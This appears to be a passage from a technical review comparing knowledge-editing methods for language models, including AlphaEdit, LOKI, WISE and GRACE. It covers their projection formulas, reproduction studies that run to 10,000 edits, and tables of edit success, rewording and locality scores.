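Each column of $U$ is a direction, and the matching number in $\Lambda$ measures how strongly the protected keys use it. They collect the directions with values close to zero in a matrix $\hat U$ and form the projection

$$P = \hat U \hat U^{\top}$$

Multiplying any change by $P$ removes the parts that act on the other, heavily used directions. For new keys $K_1$ with target values $V_1$ and keys $K_p$ from earlier edits, AlphaEdit minimises

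$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2$$

The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third penalizes damage to earlier edits. The method therefore protects earlier edits only with a penalty, rather than with the strict constraint it applies to old knowledge.

Suppose keys have three coordinates and the third is zero for every protected key. The projection then allows only changes that act on the third coordinate. If Jordan's key is $(2, 1, 0.5)$, the editor can change Jordan's value through the third coordinate, 0.5. A protected key such as $(2, 1, 0)$ is unaffected. But a key outside the sample with a third coordinate of 0.4 would get 80% of the change intended for Jordan.

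Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, so the protection covers only knowledge whose keys resemble those in that sample. Kwon and colleagues preserved much of Qwen3's mathematical ability by using a different sample.

Even for the sampled facts, the protection is only approximate. The protected keys may use every direction at least slightly, leaving no exact solution, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its value in $\Lambda$ is below 0.01. The editor can still disturb other facts in practice, as the 22-point fall on CounterFact neighbours in the earlier table shows.

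### AlphaEdit beyond 3,000 edits

AlphaEdit preserved Llama 3's scores on six general tasks through 3,000 edits, the most Fang and colleagues tested. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main editing scores at 2,000 edits and then extended the test to 10,000. The table shows how often each model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on CounterFact.

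| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Suresh and Hariharan conclude that the protection fails after about 5,000 edits, but they leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. The recovery seems implausible. Even if all of the last 5,000 edits worked, a final score of 97.8% means that at least 95.7% of the first 5,000 held, yet only 48.3% of those same edits had worked at the halfway point. Later edits to other facts are unlikely to have repaired the failed ones, so the tests at 5,000 edits were probably faulty, at least for GPT-J.

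The evidence for the decline on Llama 3 is stronger. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, with most of the loss coming after 5,000 to 7,000 edits. It also got much worse at XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that sound unsafe.

*HiEdit* also found a collapse after 8,000 zsRE edits were made one at a time to Llama 3. RLEdit and HiEdit both use trained networks to calculate each change, and HiEdit also chooses which layers to change for each edit. The last column averages the scores on the earliest edits and their rewordings.

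| Editor | Edit success | Rewordings | Locality | Earliest edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.6% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 38.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 16.2% | 14.6% | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| RLEdit | 81.4% | 79.5% | 42.7% | 70.7% |
| HiEdit | 82.1% | 80.0% | 48.4% | 75.2% |

After AlphaEdit, the model scored worse than before editing on every measure, including the questions it had been edited to answer. Applying the edits one at a time probably contributed, because AlphaEdit's usual sequential update omits a correction that would make it match the batch result. RLEdit and HiEdit scored above the unedited model even on locality. This locality score measures accuracy, so the edits may have taught the model something about the questions' format.

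AlphaEdit's performance also depends on the type of model. It worked on Qwen2.5 3B, but on Gemma 2 2B it reached only 45% edit success on CounterFact and 0.4% on zsRE. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that this is because Gemma rescales the edited layer's output, which AlphaEdit's calculation does not account for. They also report a failure on Phi-3, but the test probably wasn't working on that model, because the unedited Phi-3 already preferred the false answer in 46% of cases, compared with 8% to 22% for the other models.

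Suresh and Hariharan also found incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even in models that scored 99% on edit success. After they replaced a faulty text-generation function, the unedited models' scores moved closer to the published ones, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. They could not tell whether the editing or the remaining code caused this. In either case, comparing the probabilities of two answers would not detect the incoherence.

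### LOKI: protection without a sample

Collecting AlphaEdit's sample statistics for Llama 3 took about 56 hours on one graphics processor. LOKI, the editor of Eskandar and colleagues, avoids this by finding unused directions in the weights themselves. In Llama 3 8B, the matrix it edits turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096, so at least 10,240 input directions have no effect on the output. LOKI trains on each edit by gradient descent but allows changes $\Delta$ only in those directions:

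$$W\Delta^{\top} = 0$$

REVIVE also takes its protected directions from the weights, but it blocks only the dominant ones.

Eskandar and colleagues support LOKI with a theorem that the matrix discards any direction absent from the training data. Protecting old knowledge requires the converse, that any direction the matrix discards is absent from the training data. Such directions may well be present in the data, and an edit can make them affect the output. They also found that the directions LOKI uses overlap with AlphaEdit's more than random ones would, but not completely. The evidence for LOKI is therefore its results rather than the theorem.

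For each edit, LOKI also selects the layers whose activations depend strongly on the model's final output and weakly on its input. Eskandar and colleagues tested both parts over 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, keeping the rest of the method the same.

| Version | Edit success | Rewordings | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Projection only | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Layer selection only | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
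| Both | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The projection provides most of the locality, while layer selection helps more with rewordings. The gap between LOKI and AlphaEdit was larger on the corrected biographies, where the targets are whole sentences. After 600 edits to Llama 3, perplexity on the corrections was 1.14 with LOKI and about 9,000 with AlphaEdit. Locality was 0.85 with LOKI and 0.05 with AlphaEdit.

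### WISE: old knowledge and edits in separate matrices

WISE copies one of the model's MLP matrices and makes all edits in the copy. For each input, it compares the outputs of the two matrices and uses the copy only if they differ enough. This protects the original knowledge as long as WISE picks the right matrix. The edits still share one matrix and can interfere with each other, so WISE trains groups of edits on different subsets of the copy's parameters and then merges the results.

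The merging does not fully prevent forgetting. WISE's earliest edits deteriorated as 3,000 more were made, and it also lost many edits in the vision-language study. KDE, an editor by Xu, Lan and colleagues, has a similar design but adds a projection like AlphaEdit's. This projection protects the directions used by earlier edits instead of those used by original knowledge. After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 2, KDE kept more of the edits than WISE (0.95 compared with 0.77) but disturbed slightly more unrelated answers (0.94 on locality compared with 1.00).

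### Protection by staying inactive

High locality can mean that an editor stores new facts without disturbing others, or that its edits rarely take effect. Comparing scores on edits and rewordings with the unedited model's helps tell these apart. If the unedited model scores $s_0$ and the edited model $s$, the share of the possible improvement that the editor achieved is

$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

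The next table applies this to Eskandar and colleagues' results for Llama 3 after 1,000 zsRE edits. Their main comparison doesn't include the unedited model, so the calculation uses Fang and colleagues' scores for it, 0.37 for edits and 0.36 for rewordings. Those scores come from a slightly different version of Llama 3, so the percentages are approximate.

| Editor | Edit success | Rewordings | Locality | Improvement on edits | Improvement on rewordings |
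|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 73% | 69% |
| Defer | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.00 | none | none |
| GRACE | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 100% | 2% |
| WISE | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 27% | 27% |
| AlphaEdit | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 62% | 81% |
| LOKI | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 86% | 80% |

(AlphaEdit's higher score on rewordings than on the edits themselves is odd, and the two figures may be in the wrong order.)

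Defer and GRACE had perfect locality, but Defer never succeeded on rewordings and GRACE almost never did. WISE did equally well on edits and rewordings, so sensitivity to wording was not its problem. By the end of the stream, most edits had been lost or no longer took effect.

On the corrected biographies, GRACE's locality was also 1.00, but its perplexity on the corrections rose from 1.4 after one edit to 71 after ten. Defer's perplexity was also about 71, so both methods were probably leaving the original model's output unchanged. *Aging with GRACE* had reported a perplexity of 7.1 on similar corrections, which suggests the later test used settings that didn't suit GRACE.

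Transformer-Patcher without its memory loss shows that a good score on rewordings is not enough either. An editor that stores facts without interference should do well on rewordings and leave near neighbours unchanged. For GRACE, an experimenter can check this directly by counting how many rewordings and neighbours fall within a stored radius. Editors that change the weights have no such radius, but their edits can be just as narrow. In ForgetBench, AlphaEdit kept nearly all its edits on one model but failed almost every rewording.

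LOKI is the only editor in the table that scores above 0.8 on all three measures. However, zsRE tests locality with random questions, which did not detect GRACE's interference with near neighbours, and the stream ended at 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit also preserved general abilities after 1,000 edits, but it collapsed on Llama 3 after several thousand more.
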